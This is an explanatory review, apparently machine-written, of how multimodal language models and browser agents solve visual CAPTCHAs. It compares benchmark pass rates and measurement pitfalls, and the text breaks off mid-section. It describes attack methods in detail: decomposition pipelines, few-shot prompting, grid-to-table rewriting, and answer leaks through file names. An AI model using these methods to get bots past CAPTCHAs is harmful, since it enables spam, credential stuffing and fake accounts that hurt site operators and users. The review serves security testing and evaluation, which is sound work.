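# Multimodal language models and visual CAPTCHAs: measuring whether a puzzle still keeps bots out

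## What a visual CAPTCHA protects and what multimodal models change

A visual CAPTCHA is an automated test that requires a visitor to solve a picture puzzle before using a website. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) defined a CAPTCHA as a test that a program can generate, that most people can pass and that current computer programs cannot. A CAPTCHA therefore protects a site only while people can solve its puzzles more reliably than software can, and for several kinds of puzzle they no longer can.

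The bots that worry site operators do harm through volume. Von Ahn and colleagues described bots that signed up for thousands of free email accounts every minute. They also described a November 1999 poll on the website Slashdot about the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote in it, and each school finished with more than 21,000 votes while no other reached 1,000. The same article proposed CAPTCHAs against spam, programs that guess passwords by running through a dictionary, and crawlers that ignore a site's request to stay out. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well general-purpose models solve CAPTCHAs, lists similar threats: mass account creation, credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on other sites), content spam and scraping. These attacks are profitable only at scale, so a CAPTCHA can be worth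 having even if some bots get through, as long as it makes each attempt cost more than the attempt brings in.

### How one check runs

*I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) describes how reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service and the most widely used one, checks a visitor. The protected page loads a widget, a small program from the CAPTCHA provider that runs in the visitor's browser. When the visitor clicks a checkbox, the widget sends Google the site's public key, any Google cookie and the results of some browser checks. Google's risk analysis then either lets the visitor through at once or picks a puzzle.

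If there is a puzzle, the widget shows one or more images and an instruction such as "select all squares with traffic lights". The visitor submits an answer, and Google compares it with the stored one. A correct answer makes a response token valid. This token is a string of characters that shows the visitor passed, and the browser sends it to the website with the sign-up form or comment.

The website's server then sends the token to Google with a secret key, and Google replies whether the check succeeded. The site should create the account only if it did. According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a token lasts two minutes and can be verified only once, which prevents an attacker from replaying it. Similarly, Cloudflare's Turnstile tokens last five minutes, and hCaptcha accepts each token only once.

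The website's server never handles the puzzle or the answer. A valid token is evidence that a person or program recently solved a puzzle, but only weak evidence of who or what solved it. The verification request has an optional field for the visitor's IP address. Sivakorn and colleagues recommended making it mandatory to stop people from earning tokens at one address and selling them for use at another. They conceded that this would not stop an attacker from sending the puzzle itself elsewhere to be solved.

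### From distorted text to reasoning puzzles

The first widespread CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted words, and programs soon began to solve them. *Gimpy* asked for three words from a cluttered image, and *EZ-Gimpy* was a one-word version. *How to Break CaptchaStar* reports that an attack Mori and Malik published in 2003 solved 92% of EZ-Gimpy images and 33% of Gimpy images. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed this kind of result because they thought a CAPTCHA either keeps programs out or leads somebody to solve a useful problem in artificial intelligence.

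Ten years later, text puzzles no longer reliably kept bots out. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), Google researchers reported that a neural network they had built to read house numbers in street photographs transcribed the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. In *Are you a robot?*, the post announcing Google's replacement, Shet (2014) wrote that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". The replacement was a checkbox, with an image-labelling puzzle when the risk analysis was unsure about a visitor. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA v2, traces the idea of labelling images to work by Chew and colleagues in 2004.

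Image grids kept bots out for about two years. The version that Sivakorn and colleagues attacked in 2016 showed a sample picture and nine candidates, usually two of which matched. Their program sent the pictures to image-annotation software, compared the descriptive tags, and chose three candidates. It passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds for each. It succeeded partly because Google's reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one wrong picture in addition to the right ones, and reused images, many of which the researchers had already labelled by hand. On 700 stored challenges, the best annotation service picked the exact set of matching pictures only 40.2% of the time.

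By 2024, reCAPTCHAv2 had settled on two layouts, a three-by-three grid of separate photographs and a single photograph cut into sixteen squares. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer trained an image classifier to solve the first layout and solved the second with an existing model that outlines objects in a picture. They report solving 100% of the CAPTCHAs, compared with 68–71% in earlier work.

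That figure counts visits on which the program eventually got through, and reCAPTCHA often served several puzzles per visit. In one series of 100 runs, the median was 13 puzzles. In the most favourable set-up, the median fell to 2 and the mean to 2.71. A person under the same conditions averaged 3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another series, the service came to treat the program as suspicious and kept serving puzzles until the researchers gave up after about 200. So by 2024 the image puzzle no longer separated people from programs, and the remaining resistance came from the risk analysis around it.

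CAPTCHA providers meanwhile added puzzles that require reasoning or more elaborate interaction, such as swapping tiles, clicking icons in order or turning an object. Wang and colleagues summarise two systems from 2025 that attempt these puzzles. Oedipus splits a reasoning puzzle into small steps before it calls a language model, and it solved 63.5% on average. Halligan, an agent built on a model that reads images, solved 60.7% of 2,600 stored puzzles and 70.6% of 3,000 live ones. These systems were less successful than earlier attacks on text CAPTCHAs, and Halligan failed on more than a third of the stored puzzles, but it handled 26 kinds of puzzle.

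### The two older attacks

Before such systems an attacker had a choice between software made for the purpose and hired people.

A specialised solver is a program trained or built for particular kinds of CAPTCHA. It can be very fast, but it works only on the kinds of puzzle it was made for. Plesner and colleagues needed about 14,000 labelled images for their classifier, which covers 13 classes of object. Their model for the sixteen-square layout recognised nine of those classes, and the program skipped the puzzle when one of the other four came up. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) later reported boats, taxis and tractors on reCAPTCHA, none of which the published classifier covers. CAPTCHA providers could therefore make a solver useless with a small change of design, which Sivakorn and colleagues give as the reason underground markets had traditionally preferred human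 labour to software.

The reply is becoming less convincing. Salman and Bicakci paired the fast classifier with a general model that takes over when the classifier is uncertain, and they trained the classifier on the general model's answers. The classifier typically learned a new category after one or two encounters, without human labeling. The combined system reached 85.4% accuracy over 16 classes.

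The other route is a human solving service, which sells CAPTCHA answers produced by paid workers. Krebs on Security (2010) described one called Captchabot, which employed people in China, India and Eastern Europe for pennies an hour and charged about a dollar per thousand answers. Changing the puzzle does little against such a service because its solvers are people. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the trade in *Re: CAPTCHAs* and concluded that CAPTCHAs could increasingly be judged in purely economic terms.

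A human service is limited by how many workers are awake and trained on the puzzle when an order comes in. When Sivakorn and colleagues sent 700 image puzzles to a long-established service, it at first turned away 147 of them because it was overloaded. Another 88 timed out. The workers solved 321, fewer than half, and answers took 22.5 seconds on average. The image puzzle was then quite new, and the researchers expected the workers to improve with practice.

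### What an off-the-shelf model adds

A multimodal large language model (MLLM), which some papers call a vision-language model, is a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. An attacker uses one off the shelf, with no training on CAPTCHAs. The attacker's program sends it the picture and the instruction, and the model returns a tile number, a count or a pair of coordinates.

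This removes the main limit of each older attack. The same request works for dice, bridges and rotated animals, so the attacker doesn't have to collect data for each puzzle type (a family of CAPTCHAs with the same rule) or recruit workers. The provider charges for each call according to how much text and image it processes, so an attacker can start small and stop at any time. The most awkward consequence for the site operator is that the old habit of changing the puzzle works less well. Naming a new object in the instruction disables a classifier with a fixed list of classes, but a general model can read the new word.

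Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, show that automating a visual CAPTCHA now takes little skill. They gave a commercial AI assistant instructions in ordinary English and tested it on stored reCAPTCHA puzzles. When the grid held separate photographs, it selected exactly the right tiles in 191 of 200 puzzles. When the grid was a single photograph cut into squares, it did so in 101 of 200, and most of its errors there were off by one to three squares at the edge of an object. The assistant was also slow, averaging 83.7 seconds on a single-photograph puzzle, and a reCAPTCHA session expires after roughly two minutes. In live trials, every failure the researchers saw was a session that ran out of time.

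The same paper also tested two free models that run on an ordinary laptop. One scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and the other draws boxes around any object the user names. Neither is an MLLM, since neither answers in text, but they too needed no training on CAPTCHAs. They solved only 58% and 43.5% of stored puzzles exactly, yet they got through 92.6% of 500 live sessions. The live service allowed further puzzles after a failure, up to a limit of 20 that the researchers set, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb also think it marks answers more leniently than their all-or-nothing scoring did.

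### What the attacker can see

In a study published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Wang and colleagues define a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see and do, for attacks that use an off-the-shelf model. The attacker runs an automated browser that captures the images as the page displays them, reads the instruction and submits answers. The attacker cannot read the answer stored on the server or change the checking code, so each submission yields only a pass or a fail. The attacker sends the model images and text and gets text back, without access to its internal parameters. In a stronger version, the attacker also keeps its earlier reasoning, answers and results within a session and revises its approach after each failure.

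Wang and colleagues leave out attacks on the website itself, faults in the widget and help from human solvers. They ran their experiments on stored puzzles without contacting any live service, so their results do not include the checks on a visitor's behaviour that accompany a real CAPTCHA.

Wang and colleagues make two assumptions that affect how well their results apply to real attacks. They assume each puzzle has one correct answer, which simplifies scoring. But both reCAPTCHA studies by Sivakorn and co-authors found or inferred that the live service accepts answers with some mistakes, in which case a strict offline score will be lower than the pass rate on a real site. The scores of a bare model are also better read as a floor for what a determined attacker could reach than as the upper limit Wang and colleagues take them to be. They argue that an agent built on the model could do no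 better, because precise mouse control cannot make up for misreading the picture. But an agent can do more than move the mouse. Oedipus, for example, breaks the puzzle down before the model sees it, and Wang and colleagues themselves distinguish it from their own tests for that reason. The seven models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones have since come out.

### Four families of puzzle

Wang and colleagues' main test set has 378 puzzles of 18 types, which they sort into four families by what the visitor has to do.

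| Family | Size | Example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 types, 31 puzzles | Add up the dots on all the dice in a scene | A number |
| Pointing | 6 types, 107 puzzles | Place a dot where a car's path ends | A position in the image |
| Grid selection | 7 types, 154 puzzles | In a three-by-three grid, pick every picture that contains a named object | A set of tiles |
| Relation or rotation | 3 types, 86 puzzles | Turn an object until it faces the same way as a reference | An angle |

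Scoring depends on the form of the answer. A grid has a limited number of tiles, and each is either right or wrong. A pointing puzzle accepts any click within a certain distance of the correct position, and the designer can adjust this distance, called the tolerance. Each type has only 10 to 48 puzzles, so in the smallest types a single puzzle moves the score by ten percentage points.

### What a tester has to measure

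Accuracy is usually measured as Pass@1, the share of puzzles that a solver gets right on the first attempt. Since most sites let visitors try again, a tester also needs Success@k, the probability of at least one solve within k attempts. End-to-end latency is the time from sending the puzzle to receiving a usable answer. Cost per solve is the average spending per accepted answer, including failed attempts, and can be compared with the price of a human solving service.

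Sivakorn and Gottlieb's results show that accuracy can be misleading without the other measures. Their free models got fewer than six in ten puzzles exactly right but passed more than nine in ten live sessions. Their AI assistant was far more accurate on separate photographs, but it was so slow that they did not report a live success rate for it.

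## Measuring first-attempt accuracy on CAPTCHA images

The simplest way to test a visual CAPTCHA against a multimodal model is to collect puzzles with known answers, send the model each image with its instruction, and compare the reply with the stored answer. This requires no browser or live website. The result is a Pass@1 score. The tester needs a separate score for each puzzle type because most operators run only one or two types, and a model that averages 40% over many types may solve one of them nearly every time and another almost never.

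### COGNITION: 18 puzzle types and seven configurations

Wang and colleagues measured first-attempt accuracy on the 378 puzzles of *COGNITION*. They started from the 20 puzzle types in *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), dropped two that did not fit their set-up, corrected labels and put the answers into a common format. Luo and colleagues count only 225 puzzles, so *COGNITION* must also contain puzzles from elsewhere.

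The evaluation covered six models from 2025 in seven configurations: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the open model Qwen3-VL, and GPT-5.1 twice, once with step-by-step reasoning at a medium setting and once with it off. Each configuration got one call per puzzle, without tools or memory of earlier puzzles, and had to reply in a fixed format, such as a tile number, a pair of coordinates or a short whole number.

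Given the instruction a human visitor would see, the seven configurations averaged 42.3%. The strongest commercial models reached 50–60%, led by GPT-5 at 59.4%. Wang and colleagues then wrote clearer instructions for each puzzle type, spelling out the rules and the form of the answer. GPT-5 rose to 60.7%, GPT-5.1 from 58.1% to 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.2% to 57.1%. The overall average only rose to 43.4%. Those three gains alone would raise a plain average of the seven scores by 1.5 points, but it rose by 1.1, so the other four configurations must have lost a little overall. An attacker who carefully rewrites the instructions can expect a modest gain from a strong model and perhaps none from a weak one.

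The averages hide a wide gap between puzzle types. Wang and colleagues drew a line at 40% and sorted the types into three tiers.

| Tier | Average Pass@1 over the seven configurations | Puzzle types |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Above 40% with both sets of instructions | Bingo, Connect_Icon, Coordinates, Dart_Count, Image_Matching, Image_Recognition, Misleading_Click, Object_Match, Path_Finder, Select_Animal, Unusual_Detection |
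| Borderline | Below 40%, and about 30% with the clearer instructions | Geometry_Click |
| Hard | Roughly 20% or less with both | Patch_Select, Rotation_Match, Click_Order, Pick_Area, Place_Dot, Dice_Count |

They call 40% a working threshold. It does not correspond to any property of the puzzles, and its practical meaning depends on how many attempts a site allows. However, no puzzle type averaged between about 30% and 40%, so a threshold of 35% would have produced the same tiers.

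Averaging over models is harder to defend, because an attacker will use whichever model does best on the puzzle in front of them. Patch_Select, which asks the visitor to pick every square of a five-by-five grid that contains some object, is in the hard tier because the seven configurations average below 20%, yet GPT-5 solved 30% of those puzzles. The best score on each puzzle type is more useful to an operator, and it changes quickly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates as high as 90% on Bingo, a puzzle about swapping two cells to complete a line, from models that came out after the ones in *COGNITION*.

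### Adding solved examples

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples before the question. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 two such examples for each of the six hard CAPTCHA types and otherwise left the test unchanged.

| Type | Task | Puzzles in the set | GPT-5 with clearer instructions | GPT-5 with two examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click_Order | Click icons in the order shown in a reference image | 10 | 10% | 25% |
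| Dice_Count | Add up the dots on all the dice in a scene | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| Patch_Select | Pick every square of a five-by-five grid that contains an object | 10 | 30% | 0% |
| Pick_Area | Click the largest outlined region | 30 | 20% | 0% |
| Place_Dot | Put a dot where a car's path ends | 32 | 15% | 0% |
| Rotation_Match | Turn an object to match a reference direction | 48 | 0% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help only a little and do not change which types are hard. They write that the four types with a zero in the last column "remain unsolved", but on three of them GPT-5 did worse with the examples than without. On Patch_Select it described the example picture instead of the picture in the question, decided that the object was absent, and selected nothing. That is a fault in this particular prompt, and an attacker who noticed it would leave the examples out.

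On Rotation_Match, by contrast, GPT-5 failed every puzzle without examples and solved half with them. Its failures without examples look more like a misunderstanding of what answer was required than an inability to see which way an object points. Wang and colleagues therefore reclassify the type as nearly broken, which leaves five hard types.

The few-shot test was probably very small. Every score is a multiple of 25%, and the discussion of failures mentions four sampled puzzles each for Dice_Count and Patch_Select. If each type had four test puzzles, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 60%.

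### A check on outside puzzles

The 378 puzzles in the main set come from one collection and may have quirks, so Wang and colleagues added 80 puzzles from other sources, in three types that the main set does not contain. They tested all seven configurations on the added puzzles, using the clearer instructions.

| Type | Puzzles | Solved, all configurations together | Best single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
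| Hole_Counting: pick the tiles whose shapes have a given number of holes | 20 | 0 of 140 (0%) | 0% |
| Symbol_Count: count symbols in a partly covered grid | 30 | 6 of 210 (2.9%) | 10.0% |
| Relation_Match: pick the object that fits a described relation in a 3D scene | 30 | 17 of 210 (8.1%) | 16.7% |

These scores are lower than almost anything in the main set, and even the best configuration stays well under 40%. They support the claim that 2025 models had difficulty counting in clutter and tying objects to positions beyond a single collection. But Wang and colleagues chose these puzzles because they had the features that had already defeated the models, and two of the three types come from *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, whose puzzles were designed to stop AI agents. The outside set therefore tests only whether the hard features stay hard. Nobody drew a fresh sample of easy-looking puzzles to see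 whether the broken types stay broken elsewhere, although the reCAPTCHA results of Sivakorn and Gottlieb suggest that separate-photograph grids do.

### CAPTCHA-X and step-by-step reasoning

*COGNITION* varied the instructions, while Song, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Vision*, varied whether the model had to reason in writing before answering. Their benchmark, CAPTCHA-X, has 1,839 puzzles of seven types, collected from live websites. The puzzles include image grids from reCAPTCHA and hCaptcha, board and icon puzzles from the Chinese provider GeeTest, and puzzles about objects in a 3D scene. The model replies with click coordinates, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every click is right and in the right order.

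In the first version of the CAPTCHA-X paper, from October 2025, seven models averaged 21.9% when they had to give coordinates immediately. The November revision covers ten models, and the average falls to 15.7%, partly because two of them solved nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 60% in the same test. The average therefore depends as much on which weak models the researchers included as on the puzzles. The best model on CAPTCHA-X did about as well as the best one on *COGNITION*.

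When the researchers asked the models for written reasoning first, accuracy rose from roughly 21% to 27% in the October version and from 15.7% to nearly 22% in the November one. These are relative gains of 27.5% and 38.75%, or about six percentage points each. Song and colleagues report that the improvement is highly significant, and there is no reason to doubt that some of it is real.

The gain from reasoning is uneven. Claude Opus 4 nearly doubled its average, from 11% to 21%, while the open model Qwen2.5-VL gained less than one point and got worse on some types. In the October table, hCaptcha alone accounts for almost half of the total gain. Several models that scored at or near zero on hCaptcha without reasoning scored between 24% and 43% with it. The hCaptcha baselines also look unreliable. The October table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.35% on hCaptcha without reasoning, but a table comparing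 solvers in the revision gives the same model 0% in what should be the same condition. One of those numbers must be a mistake or come from a different set-up, and the total gain is hard to measure when it depends heavily on such baselines.

Song and colleagues then built a pipeline that calls a model several times for each puzzle. The first step decides whether the puzzle is a grid. If it is, another step rewrites the picture as a table of symbols so the model can reason about rows and columns. For other puzzles, the model writes out its reasoning, and another step finds the positions of the objects it names. A checking step rejects reasoning that contradicts itself, and the last step produces the clicks.

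The pipeline averaged 83.9%, counting the better of its two versions for each puzzle type. The version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.6% on its own. The agent Halligan scored higher on two of the seven types, with 92% against the pipeline's 67.44% on GeeTest's board game Gobang, and 98% against 93% on GeeTest's icon-swapping puzzle.

OpenAI's o3 model solved an average of 6% of puzzles without written reasoning, 12% with it, and 78% inside Song and colleagues' pipeline. They present the pipeline as evidence that reasoning alone is enough to solve real CAPTCHAs, but these scores suggest that nearly all of the gain came from splitting the task into steps and converting the picture into a form that the model handles well. This explanation is more worrying for an operator, because a few extra calls to the same ordinary model turned one of the weaker solvers into a strong one.

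### Two studies, one model, opposite scores

Song and colleagues also tested three puzzle types from *Open CaptchaWorld*, the collection behind *COGNITION*, so the results can be roughly compared. Without reasoning or the pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55% of Click Order puzzles and 43.33% of Animal puzzles. The pipeline reached 85% on Click Order and 90% on Animal. In *COGNITION*, Click_Order is a hard type with an average accuracy of about 20% or less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more than 90% of Select_Animal puzzles.

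The two studies disagree in opposite directions on what appear to be the same two CAPTCHA types. The Click_Order comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues do not give Gemini's own score in their text, but the Animal comparison does not have this problem. The answer format probably explains part of the disagreement. In *COGNITION* the model names the cells that contain the animal, while in the other test it must give click coordinates for each one. A model that easily recognises a fox can still give coordinates that fall in the next cell.

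### What CAPTURE and MCA-Bench add

Two larger benchmarks measure different things. In *CAPTURE*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) collected 61,464 puzzles of 25 types from 31 CAPTCHA vendors and tested 11 models, most of them older than those in *COGNITION*. The models answer in words, for example by describing where a slider should go. Zhang and Zhou also had people attempt each type under realistic conditions, with success rates between 87% and 99.9%.

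No model came near that on all types, though some did on single types. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 97.5% of the three-by-three grids in which the visitor picks photographs of a named thing. The 11 models averaged 49% on those grids and 1% on jigsaw puzzles. When Zhang and Zhou cropped the instruction away from the picture and had the models re-read and describe both, average accuracy rose on 24 of the 25 types.

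In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model solves CAPTCHAs after training on them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, by training it further on examples of a single task. They did this separately for 20 tasks, producing one specialised copy per task, and tested each copy on 200 new puzzles. The copies beat the people who took the same test on seven of the 20 tasks, including three-by-three grids (96% against 88%) and distorted words (98.5% against 84%). Before fine-tuning, the model had read only 2% of the distorted words correctly, even with two attempts.

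The trained model still scored low on some puzzles. When asked to click the two misplaced tiles of a three-by-three picture, it scored 1.5% and people scored 80.5%. When asked for three numbers adding up to a given total, it scored 2.5% and people scored 78%. An operator can take from *MCA-Bench* that a low score from an off-the-shelf model does not show that the score would stay low after training on a few thousand examples. People's first-attempt scores ranged from 72% to 98.5%, so the human score to compare a model with is rarely 100%. Wang and colleagues took their human baseline from earlier studies instead of testing people.

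### Choices that change the score

**Real or synthetic puzzles.** Puzzles from live sites are the ones an attacker faces, but someone has to label them. For *CAPTURE*, a model drafted the labels and 25 testers corrected them. Any remaining error lowers a perfect solver's score. Generated puzzles come with exact answers in any quantity, and Wu and colleagues made most of theirs this way, but a generator can easily produce puzzles that are simpler or harder than those in use. Researchers' descriptions of their data are not much help in telling the two kinds apart. Wang and colleagues call their 18 puzzle types real-world but also say the source collection mixes puzzles from real services with synthetic ones. Song and colleagues class the same collection as not real-world.

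A model may also have seen a public puzzle and its answer in training, which Zhang and Zhou gave as a reason for collecting their own puzzles. This matters more each year, since a benchmark from 2025 has had time to enter the training data of models tested on it now. An operator who can draw a fresh sample from their own provider avoids both problems.

The benchmarks use different rules for which clicks count as correct. *COGNITION* accepts clicks within a small distance of a stored point. Song and colleagues criticise fixed distances because the stored point is wherever somebody happened to click, which may not be the middle of the object. They instead marked the whole valid area by hand. Wu and colleagues accept any click inside a box drawn around the target.

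The choice of scoring rule can make a large difference. Suppose an icon is 60 pixels square and the rule accepts clicks within 15 pixels of its centre. The accepted circle covers about a fifth of the icon, so a solver that always hits the icon but lands at random within it would score about 20% under this rule and 100% under a rule that accepts the whole icon. A tester can avoid committing to one rule by recording how far each click lands from the target, which makes it easy to calculate the score for any tolerance. Song and colleagues also record these distances.

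**Answer format.** *CAPTURE* turns a dice puzzle into a yes-or-no question: does the number on the left equal the sum of the dice? The 11 models averaged 49.8%, about what guessing would score if the two answers were equally common. *COGNITION*'s Dice_Count asks for the total itself. The average was about 20% or less, and GPT-5 solved none. Both results are consistent with models that cannot add up dice in a picture, but the *CAPTURE* result is above the 40% line. A tester therefore needs to know what guessing would score before calling a type broken. Guessing scores 20% with five options, and about 0.2% on a three-by-three grid where one or more tiles can be right, because there are 511 possible selections.

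A model that can describe the right movement may not be able to make it. Cropping and re-reading raised the average on *CAPTURE*'s slider puzzles from 10.8% to 80.3%, the largest gain in the study, but the models only had to describe the movement. In *MCA-Bench*, where the model has to make the movement, even the trained model scored only 36% on a sliding block, while people scored 74%. Zhang and Zhou say that their method tests understanding and not the physical action, so their slider score is not the share of sliders that a bot would get past.

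Rules about reply format can also distort the result. Where a provider offered no way to enforce the format, Wang and colleagues told the model to return only the structured answer and discarded replies with extra text. An attacker would extract the answer from such replies with a few lines of code. A tester should count unreadable replies separately, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for an inability to solve the puzzle.

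Asking a model for an immediate answer does not always switch reasoning off, because some models reason internally before they reply, whatever the prompt says. Comparing a model with and without reasoning is cleaner when the tester uses the provider's own setting, as Wang and colleagues did with the two configurations of GPT-5.1. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should report results from the best setting and the time each answer takes, because more reasoning usually means a slower answer.

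### How many puzzles a score needs

GPT-5 solved one of ten Click_Order puzzles. Its observed success rate was 10%, but ten puzzles are a small sample of the Click_Order puzzles the service could generate. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit this result.

If a model solves one of ten CAPTCHA images on the first attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its true solve rate p runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The upper end is the rate at which at most one solve in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time. The chance of no solves is (1 − p)^10 and the chance of exactly one is 10p(1 − p)^9, and setting their sum to 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.445. The lower end is the rate at which at least one solve would happen only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.0025.

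That range includes 40%, the line between broken and hard, so one solve in ten is not enough to show, at the usual 95% level, that a puzzle type falls below it. If the true rate were exactly 40%, a tester would see one solve or none in 4.6% of ten-attempt tests. Such a result is unlikely for any single type, but more likely to occur somewhere among 18 types and seven configurations.

The same method gives the following intervals for other results.

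| Solved | Tested | Pass@1 | 95% interval | Where this result occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% | |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% | GPT-5 on Click_Order |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | GPT-5 on Patch_Select |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% | |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% | |
| 6 | 30 | 20% | 8% to 39% | GPT-5 on Pick_Area |
| 0 | 48 | 0% | 0% to 7% | GPT-5 on Rotation_Match |
| 3 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4% | Trained model on *MCA-Bench*'s misplaced tiles |

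A ten-puzzle test can show that a CAPTCHA type is broken if the model solves eight. It can show that the model's solve rate is below 40% only if the model solves none. If the model solves 20% of the puzzles, the tester needs about 30 to reach that conclusion. Small tests are therefore better at identifying weak CAPTCHAs than at confirming strong ones, but operators choosing a CAPTCHA want that confirmation.

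The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so a larger sample narrows it without showing how the model would do with a different prompt. GPT-5 solved none of 48 Rotation_Match puzzles, which gives a narrow interval, but its accuracy rose to 50% when the prompt included two solved examples.

*CAPTURE* contains more than 61,000 puzzles, but nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/19, 1/21 or 1/38, which suggests that each model answered only a few dozen puzzles per type at most. Solving 9 of 19 puzzles gives a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 71%. One type, Letters Illusion, has only 26 puzzles, so the lowest score above zero would be 3.8% if whole puzzles were counted. The table contains scores of 0.2%, so Zhang and Zhou must have counted something else, perhaps individual words.

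The averages in *COGNITION* rest on more data, because seven configurations tried each puzzle. For a type with ten puzzles, that makes 70 attempts, and 14 solves in 70 would give an interval of roughly 11% to 31%, below 40%. But the 70 attempts involve only ten different pictures. If those ten are unusually hard for their type, all seven configurations fail together, and the interval is too narrow. Adding an eighth model would not fix this, so the tester has to collect more puzzles.

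## Testing models that act in a browser

An offline test such as *COGNITION* ends when the model returns the right tile or coordinates. A live page also requires turning that answer into clicks. A computer-use agent is a model that views a screen and can click, drag and type. It receives a screenshot and chooses one action, the page responds, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps or time.

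Acting in a browser adds several ways to fail. The agent has to find the puzzle on the page, sometimes behind a start screen. It then has to turn a description such as "the end of the road" into an exact position, a step called grounding, and click or drag within the tolerance. If the page changes, for example because a grid replaces a tile the agent has just clicked, the agent has to notice. Finally, it has to press the submit button before the session expires, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb's AI assistant did not always do.

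Small failure rates at each step add up over a whole puzzle. Suppose an agent picks the right answer 90% of the time and gets through each of four further steps 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it passes about 73% of puzzles (0.9 × 0.95⁴).

### Four tests of the whole loop

Four groups have measured how often agents get past CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, Luo and colleagues ran agents on Open CaptchaWorld, which later supplied the puzzle types for *COGNITION*. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built and tested the agent Halligan. In *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents and then made the conditions harsher. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the largest of the four test sets in *CAPTCHAARENA*.

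| Test | Date | Puzzles | Best agent without CAPTCHA training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | 225 of 20 types | OpenAI's o3, 40.0% | 93.3% |
| Halligan's benchmark | August 2025 | 2,600 of 26 types | Halligan, 60.7% | |
| HLL, uncluttered pages | June 2026 | 10 families | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% | |
| CaptchaArena | September 2026 | 4,000 of 20 types | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69.2% | 94.1% |

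These scores do not show a trend, because the tests use different puzzles and graders and allow the agent different actions. Two of the tests included GPT-5.4, which scored 70.0% on HLL and 49.4% on CaptchaArena. It solved 68.5% of the sliders in HLL and 13.5% of those in CaptchaArena.

### Open CaptchaWorld: one puzzle of each type

Luo and colleagues made their own puzzles because the commercial ones are proprietary. Designers drew some of the images and GPT-4o generated the rest. The team tested nine models connected to Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a language model control a web browser. o3 scored highest, followed by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25%, and the other six scored 20% or less.

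The test page showed each puzzle type once, so an agent saw only 20 of the 225 puzzles, and o3's 40% score means it solved eight. If we treat the 20 puzzles as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for o3's score is 19% to 64%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved five, which gives an interval of 9% to 49%. The agents clearly did far worse than people, but the sample is too small to tell which of the three was best.

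The published results are also inconsistent. In a separate table, Luo and colleagues list the puzzle types that each agent solved. With one puzzle per type, an agent's score should equal its number of solved types divided by 20, but the two don't match for five of the nine models. The table lists seven solved types for o3, which would be 35%. It lists five for o1, which would be 25%, but o1's overall score is 5%. GPT-4o's score of 5.7% is not a multiple of 5%, so the researchers must have counted at least some runs differently from the way they describe.

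Many entries in that table probably rest on a single attempt. One success in one attempt gives a 95% interval for the pass rate of 2.5% to 100%, and one failure gives 0% to 97.5%. A single success can therefore prove that an agent is able to solve a type of puzzle, but it gives almost no information about how often an attacker would get through. Nor does a single failure show that the puzzle is hard. Only two of the nine agents solved Bingo in 2025, and less than a year later *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reported pass rates of up to 90% on it for newer models.

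The descriptions of o3's failures are more useful than the scores because they show at which step it went wrong. On Place Dot, o3 correctly decided that the dot belonged at the end of the path, then repeatedly clicked near the centre of the picture. On a slider puzzle, it understood the goal but could not work out and make the exact movement. On Object Match, which asks for a picture with a given number of objects, it looked for clues in the image file names and the page's text instead of counting.

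That last failure was possible only because the agent could read the page's code as well as its pictures. The agent failed here, but file names or hidden labels that describe the pictures would reveal the answer. Operators can easily use neutral file names instead.

### CaptchaArena: the same types with more puzzles

Zhang and colleagues reused the 20 puzzle types of Open CaptchaWorld and generated new puzzles, with 200 per type in the test set. Each agent worked on a screen of fixed size and could take a screenshot, click at a position, type text, drag from one position to another, or hold the mouse button down for a set time. There was no library between the model and the screen, so the agent had to supply every position in pixels. It had 15 steps per puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the server accepted the agent's submission.

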